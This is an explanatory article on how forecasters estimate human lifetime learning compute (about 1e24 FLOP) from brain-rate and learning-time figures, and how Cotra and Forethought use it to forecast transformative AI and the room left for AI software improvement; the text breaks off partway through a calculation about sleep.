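# Human lifetime learning compute and the room left for AI software improvement

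## What is lifetime learning compute, and why do AI forecasters estimate it?

Lifetime learning compute is an estimate of the computation it takes to turn a newborn into a competent adult. Forecasters calculate it by multiplying the speed a computer would need to match a human brain by the number of seconds a person takes to grow up and become good at a job. The figure they usually quote is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

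AI companies also use computation to train their systems, and comparing that amount with human lifetime learning compute gives a crude measure of how efficiently machines learn relative to people. Forecasters have used this comparison to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world. More recently, they have used it to estimate how much better AI could get if researchers improved its software without adding chips.

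### Counting computation

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate. Because the totals in AI are so large, forecasters write 10 to the power of 24 as 1e24 and compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000.

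Training compute is the total computation used to train an AI model, as an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. Running the model also takes computation, but a single use takes far less than training. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 1e10 FLOP it needs to label one picture.

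A brain learns while it works, with no separate training phase, so the natural way to total its learning compute is to multiply its running rate by time. This "brain rate" is the FLOP/s judged sufficient for a computer to do what a brain does. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. "The brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s" is shorthand for this estimate of what a computer would need, which doesn't assume that neurons do anything resembling floating-point arithmetic.

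### The standard calculation

The first formula is a single multiplication:

**Lifetime learning compute = brain rate × seconds of learning**

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked it through with round numbers. She supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's rate, that makes

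1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP.

Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents (15 + 9 = 24), so a tenfold error in either factor changes the answer by one OOM. The answer doesn't depend on how fast the learning happens. Byrnes points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that Cotra's years are subjective. A simulated brain running at ten times normal speed would complete 30 years of learning in three calendar years, using the same number of operations.

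That was about ten times the compute of the largest training run of 2019, in which DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. The total was still cheap for something that might transform the world. Byrnes reports Cotra's estimate that 1e24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

The second formula turns the lifetime figure into a comparison:

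**Gap to human learning (in OOMs) = log10 (AI training compute ÷ lifetime learning compute)**

The logarithm counts the factors of ten between the two totals. The standard example comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper supposes that a future AI able to do the work of human AI researchers takes 1e28 FLOP to train. Dividing by 1e24 gives 1e4, whose logarithm is 4. Such an AI would be four OOMs less efficient to train than a person, meaning it would need 10,000 times as much computation to reach similar abilities.

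The formula measures relative efficiency only when the AI and the person end up in "a similar place", meaning about equally capable. For AlphaStar, the formula gives a gap of minus one OOM, which would mean that it learned ten times more efficiently than a human. But AlphaStar learned to play only one game, and a 32-year-old can do far more. Forethought therefore also assumes that its AI, once running, matches a human expert per unit of computation. The paper calls this a "very toy calculation" and widens the answer to between two and six OOMs.

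### Estimating what a transformative AI would need

Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when it might become affordable to train a "transformative model". By this she meant an AI that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked separately how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and in what year some project could pay for it, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms.

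Trends could help estimate how much compute would be affordable, but not how much a transformative model would need, because nobody had trained one. Cotra therefore turned to biology. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to her report in 2022, describes her as treating the brain as a "proof of concept" because whatever computation "trained" it was evidently enough to produce general intelligence, and so might hint at what a machine would need.

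What counts as the brain's training is open to interpretation, and Cotra set out six hypotheses. Her lifetime anchor assumes that our algorithms should learn about as efficiently as people do, so training a transformative model would take roughly as much compute as a child's brain uses while growing up. Her evolution anchor counts the activity of every animal brain since the first neurons, which she put at about 1e41 FLOP, 17 OOMs more than the lifetime anchor. For three others, she used only the brain's rate of computation, from which she estimated the model's size, and then calculated the training compute from the amount of data that neural networks of that size seem to need. Their medians range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. For the last, she based the number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

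The lifetime anchor was by far the lowest of the six, and Cotra trusted it least, giving it a weight of 5% according to Epoch AI. One reason was that if something near 1e24 FLOP were enough, many rich companies could already have afforded to build a model worth trillions of dollars, and none had. Even when she assumed the hypothesis was correct, she raised its median by about three OOMs to allow for ways in which machines learn less efficiently than children. Some accounts of her work, including Epoch's, therefore give 1e27 as the figure for the lifetime anchor, although multiplying the brain's computation rate by the number of seconds spent learning gives 1e24.

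Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, which looked too late by 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was nearer 200%. Cotra had said in the report that she had studied this component least. The error matters to the later history of the lifetime figure because it shifted attention from how much hardware AI would need to how fast software was reducing that amount.

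### A level for AI software to reach and pass

In this debate, "software" covers every source of AI progress except additional computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists neural network design, training algorithms, ways of getting good data, methods of prompting a finished model, and the "scaffolding" programs that let a model use tools. Software progress is improvement in any of these with the hardware held fixed.

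Software here includes training data, which seems to account for much of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known model recipe and public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, better data had multiplied compute efficiency by 12.0 and better models by 3.7. Their models were tiny by commercial standards and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

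Researchers measure software progress mainly through training efficiency. They fix a level of performance and record how much training compute each year's best method needs to reach it. For image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, Forethought cites an Epoch estimate that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

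Effective compute combines hardware and software in one figure by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base date. A lab that doubles its training compute and halves the compute needed for any given result has quadrupled its effective compute. According to the Epoch figures that Astral Codex Ten uses, actual training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year and efficiency about 3.0-fold, for a combined 10.7-fold. Cotra's assumptions had implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year.

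The pace may have changed since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The decline reflects bigger training runs as well as better software, so it does not translate directly into a rate of efficiency gains. The faster decline is still a reason to treat "tenfold a year" as a description of the first half of the decade.

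This bears on what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought uses the name ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. Such systems could improve their own software, and the improved versions, being better or more numerous researchers, could improve it again. If each round came faster than the one before, with no additional hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. It could continue only until it reached what Forethought calls the effective limits of software, beyond which no further gain is possible on the same chips.

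Nobody can observe those limits, but the human figure gives forecasters one reference point short of them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) made an early version of the argument. It projected that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 1e29 FLOP to train. If each of the model's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and software could improve by at least that much. The standard version of the argument, published five months later, uses 1e28 FLOP and so gets four orders of magnitude.

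Cotra used the lifetime figure to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Forethought assumes very capable AI has already arrived and uses the same figure to estimate how much further software could improve. An error in the figure therefore affects the two estimates differently. Suppose the true brain rate is 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times the usual value. Cotra's lifetime anchor rises to 1e25 FLOP, so transformative AI requires more training compute and its forecast arrival moves later. In Forethought's calculation, the AI's training compute stays at 1e28 FLOP, so the gap shrinks from four orders of magnitude to three, and a software intelligence explosion could improve AI less before reaching human learning efficiency.

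If the estimate of the brain's computing rate is about right, every competent adult shows that some learning process can reach expert performance with roughly 1e24 FLOP. An AI that needs 10,000 times more is therefore using more than learning itself requires. This evidence is incomplete because evolution has already shaped newborns' brains, and the lifetime total leaves that out. Knowing that such learning is possible also doesn't give engineers a way to write the software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard to create.

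It also sets no ceiling on efficiency. Forethought says that "the human brain is not the physical limit of training efficiency". People die before they can gather more than a few decades of experience, and they spend only a small part of that time studying anything relevant to their work. Signals also travel slowly between distant parts of the brain. AI developers do not have to accept any of these constraints. Forethought guesses that removing them and others like them would add a further 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human efficiency, but calls this a "massive remaining uncertainty". The low end of that range equals the four-OOM gap between the AI and the human in the standard case.

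## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

No instrument can measure the brain's computing rate in FLOP/s. The 1e15 FLOP/s in the standard calculation is Carlsmith's judgement, reached after consulting more than 30 experts and trying four estimation methods. His academic background is in philosophy, and he offers the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

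Carlsmith asked what rate would let a computer match the brain on any cognitive task, which is different from counting the operations the brain performs. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary of the same work, explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river, and the only bridge you can study is steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the job of all that steel. You would then know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. It would also make little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

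The lifetime figure has the same limitation. It is an amount of compute that should be enough, but far less could also be enough. The estimate also assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication capacity it needs, which real machines often lack.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model each part of the brain's machinery. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long, branching fibre. Each branch meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse. A spike arriving there usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Whatever else happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

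The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

**Brain rate = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike**

Most estimates put the number of synapses between 1e14 and 1e15. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, and that a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what each arriving spike does. The two ends of the range are then

1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s

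1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

The geometric means of the two ranges are about 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses per second and 10 FLOP per arriving spike, which multiply to about 1e15 FLOP/s.

On average, neurons fire far less often than the 100 times a second assumed in several older estimates of the brain's computing power, though some can exceed that rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he put the average in the cortex at 0.16. The research group AI Impacts combined several kinds of evidence and made a best guess of 0.1 to 2. Using 2 instead of 1 would only double the top of the range for operations per second.

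The number of FLOP needed per spike is harder to estimate. The low estimate of 1 FLOP comes from representing a synapse as a single stored number, its weight, which the computer adds to the receiving neuron's running total whenever a spike arrives. No multiplication is necessary, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds, which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated would take 40 FLOP to compute.

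A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The compute this adds may not be negligible, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A simulation may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, while a typical synapse receives at most about one spike per second. The amount of compute depends on how much detail the neuron model includes.

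| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI | 1 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 | 1,000 | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the task requires. This part of the budget therefore also runs from 1e13 to 1e17. The matching ranges don't independently confirm each other because, as he acknowledges, he didn't analyse the components separately. He started from 1 FLOP per spike and checked how many complications an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover.

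He adds almost nothing for the brain's other forms of signalling. Neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, but these spread slowly, act on whole groups of cells, and may take some 400 spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also seem to process some information. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Even if modelling a glial cell took as much compute as modelling a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the total, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

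A more consequential choice is to count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, even 1 FLOP per update comes to between 1e17 and 1e18 FLOP/s, so the low end of this range is the high end of the range above. Carlsmith sees no need to count operations at synapses where nothing is happening, but he concedes that his estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

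The method could just as easily overshoot, because nobody knows which level of description matters. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with the V100, an Nvidia AI chip with about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 1e14 FLOP/s it actually performs. A brain model that tracks every cell may likewise use more computation than necessary, because recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

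Simulating a small animal could in principle show which details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is not a reason to raise estimates of the brain's operations per second. But it means the mechanistic method had never passed a test on a complete nervous system.

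### Whether the rate includes learning

The lifetime formula should use the computation rate of a brain that is learning, and experience with AI suggests that learning takes extra computation. When a standard neural network produces an answer, information passes forward through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a full training step takes about three times as much. If 1e15 FLOP/s covered only the brain's signalling, the same rule would raise the lifetime total from 1e24 to 3e24 FLOP.

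Carlsmith's estimate already includes learning, because he counts the ability to learn new tasks among the brain's abilities. For changes at synapses, he allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, the same maximum as for signalling. Counting signalling, firing and learning separately would put the top of the range at 3e17 FLOP/s, which he rounds to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the difference. Tripling his 1e15 FLOP/s to allow for training would therefore count learning twice.

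No one knows what rule the brain uses to learn, so Carlsmith compares how much computation several candidates would take. The simplest are Hebbian rules, under which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the recent firing of the two neurons it joins. These might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Researchers he consulted said that gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, would take about twice as much computation as running a network with fixed weights. The usual estimate is three times as much, but either fits within the compute budget. A model by the neuroscientists Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

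Two other observations suggest that learning takes a modest amount of computation. Lennie estimates that more than half of the energy used in the cortex goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that receive many synapses, disappeared and formed over two weeks. The mouse finding is a weak guide to the lifetime figure, though, because much of the learning the figure covers happens in childhood, when the brain is still growing.

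Carlsmith ranks learning among the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method. A slow change may still depend on fast calculations, and some forms of synaptic change depend on differences of a few milliseconds in spike timing. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a cell. Ion channels are far more numerous than synapses, so a learning rule that covered them could require much more computation. These possibilities remain open because the learning rule is unknown, but Carlsmith doesn't treat that as evidence that they are true.

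### The case that single neurons compute much more

The most specific argument for a higher rate concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine inputs in complicated ways and produce their own spikes, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so these dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

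In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how large an artificial network must be to imitate one such neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex and trained networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good fit required a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates would need about 2e10 FLOP/s. Multiplied by 1e11 neurons, that comes to 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure for the brain.

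The researchers also traced the difficulty to the currents that pass through one type of receptor, known as NMDA. When they removed these currents, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. The result is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact of poor training, because the same method found a small network when the neuron was simpler.

Carlsmith nevertheless gives the result little weight on its own. It came from a single study, then unpublished, and the researchers thought a more thorough search might find a smaller network. They also aimed to reproduce the neuron's voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Most importantly, the size of a network that predicts something doesn't measure what that thing can compute, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane wouldn't mean that the hurricane could be used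 as a supercomputer.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the work, argued that the tree shape of dendrites also limits how much computation they add. In his view, much of what dendrites do amounts to adding up a subset of the inputs and transforming the sum. Because the branches form a tree, the number of these extra transformations can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each transformation takes 10. Without dendrites, each update takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own transformation, raises this to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would be only about 11 times higher than without dendrites.

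This reply is weaker than it looks when applied to the 1e13 to 1e17 range, because it compares the dendrites with a model that already counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas the mechanistic estimate counts them only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith notes that if the computer had to update 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches per neuron every millisecond, the estimate could rise by a similar factor. An experiment could help settle the question. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task their seven-layer network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the brain performs many more operations per second. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

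### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation needed for that job to the whole brain. It doesn't require knowing what goes on inside neurons.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that performs the first stage of vision. He treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion. From his work on robot vision, he reckoned that each detection takes about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres, and he allowed ten detections a second for each:

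1e6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second.

The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by those factors gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to very different levels of light.

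More recent neural networks predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that running such networks for a whole retina would take 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith is unsure how the networks would scale to a million cells, and he doubts that the functions Moravec left out could account for so large a difference. Part of the difference is probably that Moravec estimated the compute needed to do a useful job, while the networks reproduce the tissue's exact output. The two sides in the argument over dendrites differ in the same way.

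Carlsmith also tried the visual cortex, the region that receives signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test, needs about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 1e10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, full human performance would take a network 100 times as costly, and the job would occupy 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's. That gives

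1e10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

Varying the assumptions gives a range of 1e13 to 3e17. That is close to the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith calls the key inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with prediction and movement, and nobody can say what share of it classifies images. This method also leaves out learning, because it estimates the compute needed to run a classifier that is already trained. That is a reason to multiply its result by two or three when estimating lifetime compute, an adjustment the mechanistic estimate already includes.

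### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must give off each time it erases a bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second.

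An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform about 1e21 FLOP/s. The multiplication circuits in actual digital chips erase some 500 bits per operation, which would lower the maximum to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

These limits on the brain rate would be firm only if the brain computed as digital chips do. In theory, a machine can carry out long calculations while erasing almost nothing, if it keeps the information it would need to run backwards. A brain that worked this way could do more than 1e21 FLOP/s of useful computation on 20 watts. Several of the physicists and computer scientists whom Carlsmith consulted thought this very unlikely, because such a machine must waste almost no energy and the brain wastes a great deal. A single spike in the cortex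 gives off more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive, but he doesn't treat 1e21 as a hard physical limit because the argument relies more on evidence about neurons than on Landauer's principle.

The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, estimates the brain's computing power from how fast information moves around it. Christiano estimated that a V100 moves data at least ten times as fast as a brain does. If evolution balanced communication and computation about as well as chip designers do, the brain's computing power should be no greater than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead used the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers and estimated 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

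Including memory changes the comparison again. If each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's storage would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s, which together would perform between 3e17 and 3e18 FLOP/s. Comparisons with the same chip can thus give a brain rate of 1e14 FLOP/s or one more than 1,000 times higher, depending on which resource one matches. Carlsmith hadn't checked the communication estimates and put little weight on them.

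### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith gives better than even odds that a computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that it would need over 1e21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

The first statement leaves open a substantial chance, though less than even, that 1e15 is too little, and it also allows that far less would do. The two statements therefore don't mark the middle and the end of a symmetrical range. He finds the arguments for budgets below 1e13 more convincing than those for budgets above 1e17, and notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. His report gives a median of about 1e15, but only for one type of brain model.

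### Earlier estimates

Other writers' estimates had varied from 1e12 to 1e43, mostly because they were asking different questions. Moravec himself scaled up from the retina in 1988 and got 1e14 calculations per second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2e16. In 2005 he scaled up from computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement, and got 1e14 to 1e15. He allowed up to 1e19 for a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual's personality.

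At least nine authors between 1989 and 2017 made some version of the synapse calculation, with results from about 1e12 to 1e17. Carlsmith points out that their rough agreement is weak evidence, because a flaw in their shared method would make them all wrong. Most of the variation comes from the synapse counts and firing rates they assumed. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom got 1e17 in 1998 by assuming that neurons fire 100 times a second. If he had assumed they fire once a second, he would have got about 1e15.

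The highest estimates are for emulating a brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation this would take at different levels of detail. Their estimates include 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons, 1e18 for one that tracks individual spikes, and 1e43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants leaned towards a level of detail that would take between 1e18 and 1e25. A copy of a particular person may well need that much, since it has to preserve whatever makes that brain behave as it does. But a computer that only has to do the same work can ignore details that don't affect the result, so the emulation estimates are a poor guide to the rate to use in the lifetime formula.

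## How many seconds of learning does it take to become a competent adult?

The other factor in the lifetime formula, time, is much less uncertain than the brain rate. Carlsmith's main range for the rate spans a factor of 10,000, while common ways of counting the time differ by at most a factor of about 28.

Forecasters usually use Cotra's figure of 1e9 seconds (31.7 years) for the time from infancy to peak productivity. Forethought assumes 30 years of learning, or 9.5e8 seconds, and rounds up to 1e9. Byrnes also uses about 1e9 seconds, but he has invited readers to pick another length of time.

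Counting from conception instead of birth hardly changes the total, because nine months is about 2.4e7 seconds, which adds 2.4% to a billion. Cotra considered starting at conception because that is when the body begins turning the genetic code into a plan for a brain, but concluded that it would make no material difference.

The end point is more debatable. Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, calls 30 years "way overkill", because the smartest 15-year-olds are much better programmers than most adults. Stopping at 15 would halve the total. But his example concerns exceptional people and a skill that some teenagers pick up early. It is good evidence of what a brain can learn in 15 years, but weaker evidence of how long it takes to learn everything an AI researcher does, including judging which experiments are worth running. Forethought's calculation is about AI that can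 replace such researchers, few of whom are teenagers, so an end point somewhere in the twenties or early thirties seems reasonable for that comparison.

The table shows what different choices do to the total, using a year of 3.16e7 seconds and the standard brain rate of 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Time counted | Arithmetic | Seconds | Total FLOP | Change from 1e24, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 30 × 3.16e7 | 9.5e8 | 9.5e23 | −0.02 |
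| 30 years, awake 16 hours a day | 9.5e8 × 16/24 | 6.3e8 | 6.3e23 | −0.2 |
| 18 years | 18 × 3.16e7 | 5.7e8 | 5.7e23 | −0.2 |
| 15 years | 15 × 3.16e7 | 4.7e8 | 4.7e23 | −0.3 |
| 30 years, 8 focused hours a day | 9.5e8 × 8/24 | 3.2e8 | 3.2e23 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 hours of practice in one field | 10,000 × 3,600 | 3.6e7 | 3.6e22 | −1.4 |

Apart from the last row, no two of these choices differ by more than a factor of three. Combining the cuts, by counting 8 hours a day for only 15 years, gives 1.6e8 seconds and lowers the total by 0.8 OOMs, which fits Byrnes's guess that the effect is probably less than one OOM. Only the 10,000 hours of practice lowers the total by more than one OOM.

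Counting fewer seconds of learning makes people look more efficient and widens the gap between them and an AI. In the standard case, where the AI takes 1e28 FLOP to train, the gap grows from 4 OOMs to 4.5 if only focused hours count, and to 5.4 if only the 10,000 hours count.

### Hours spent on other things

No one studies for every hour of 30 years. Forethought estimates that a machine-learning expert averages at most 8 hours a day of focused learning relevant to AI research, and plausibly much less, since school also covers subjects such as poetry and history. Counting only the relevant hours might therefore seem fairer.

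A like-for-like comparison with AI models has to include the hours a person spends on things less relevant to machine learning. A language model trained on text from the web processes recipes and football reports as well as research papers, and its training compute includes all of them. Many of the person's less relevant hours also teach something. A child playing with blocks is learning how objects behave and how to follow what other people say, and she will rely on both later.

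Cutting the hours also risks double counting. Forethought treats the time people spend on irrelevant things as one reason AI could become more efficient than human learning, worth a factor of at least 3 to 10. A forecaster who used 3.2e8 seconds for the human figure and then applied the full factor would count the same wasted hours twice.

The 10,000-hour row uses a popular rule of thumb for how much practice an expert needs, about five years of full-time work. It leaves out everything the trainee knew on the first day. Counting only a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice has the same problem. Byrnes agrees, in a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, that it is "apples-and-oranges" to compare those hours with the data used to train a self-driving car, because the teenager also has life experience. Thirty hours is about 1.1e5 seconds. A 16-year-old has been alive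 for 5e8 seconds, nearly 5,000 times as long, and has spent much of that time learning to see, judge distances and predict what other people will do.

AI developers make a similar distinction between pretraining, which gives a model broad knowledge, and fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular tasks. Ten thousand hours of practice is closer to fine-tuning, so it could serve as a benchmark for how efficiently an already capable model learns a specialty, but not for the compute needed to train a model from scratch.

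### Whether to count sleep

Leaving out sleep would remove about a third of the 30 years and lower the total by 0.2 orders of magnitude. Whether to leave it out depends on how much the sleeping brain computes and whether that computation contributes to learning.

Some of the best-known evidence that it does comes from rats. In 1994 the neuroscientists Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded groups of cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories, while rats slept, explored and then slept again. Cells that had fired together during exploration were more likely to fire together in the sleep that followed than in the sleep before. This pattern, called replay, suggests that the sleeping brain goes back over recent experience, though the recordings alone can't show that replay improved the rats' memory.

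Sleep deprivation experiments directly test how sleep affects learning. In 2000 Robert Stickgold and colleagues reported that people who had practised a visual discrimination task improved over the next few days without further practice. Others, who stayed awake for 30 hours after training and then had two full nights of recovery sleep before the test, showed no significant improvement. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation after two recovery nights, so it seems that later sleep couldn't make up for the sleep missed soon after training. However, the task was a narrow perceptual one, and the result doesn't show how much of a person's whole education depends on sleep.

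Brain-wave evidence also links sleep to changes at synapses. Most sleep is non-REM sleep, in which large, slow waves sweep across the cortex. The rest is REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. According to *The Interaction Between Sleep and Metabolism in Alzheimer’s Disease*, the slow waves are stronger after a long time awake and weaken as the night goes on. They are also stronger in the parts of the brain where synapses strengthened during the day, and weaker after drugs that reverse the strengthening. One hypothesis is that the waves restore the brain after a day's activity and learning. If so, learning would require sleep even if people learned nothing new while asleep.

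On either account, sleep is part of how the brain learns, so those hours should count toward its learning compute. Similarly, when AI developers train a model on the same text several times, they count every pass as training compute, although only the first provides new data.

If the aim is to count data, the answer is lower, because a sleeping person takes in very little from outside. Thirty years contains about 6.3e8 seconds of waking experience. Forethought counts sleeping hours too when it supposes that a person processes one data point per second for 30 years, or about 1e9 in all. Cotra also counts them when she compares people with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text). She equates this with about 100 lifetimes of experience at human reading speed, which assumes that a person reads around the clock for 32 years. Someone who read for 16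 hours a day would need about 150 lifetimes.

If we count sleeping hours, we also have to decide whether to count them at the full waking rate. The brain's energy use is a rough guide. Researchers can measure it with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive substance that resembles glucose, the brain's main fuel. Brain cells take it up but can't fully break it down, so it builds up inside them, and a scanner can detect where.

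*How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* reports that PET studies found the brain uses 12% to 44% less glucose and 25% to 40% less oxygen in non-REM sleep than in waking. The review *Sleep neuroimaging* reports that the drop is larger in deep sleep than in light sleep, and that glucose use in REM sleep is similar to or higher than in waking. Non-REM makes up 75% to 80% of sleep after infancy, according to *Shorter sleep durations in adolescents reduce power density*.

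Suppose that non-REM sleep takes up 77.5% of the night and uses 30% less energy than waking, and that REM sleep uses the same energy as waking. The average rate during sleep is then

0.775 × 0.70 + 0.225 × 1.00 ≈ 0.77 of the waking rate.

Over a day with 8 hours of sleep, the average is

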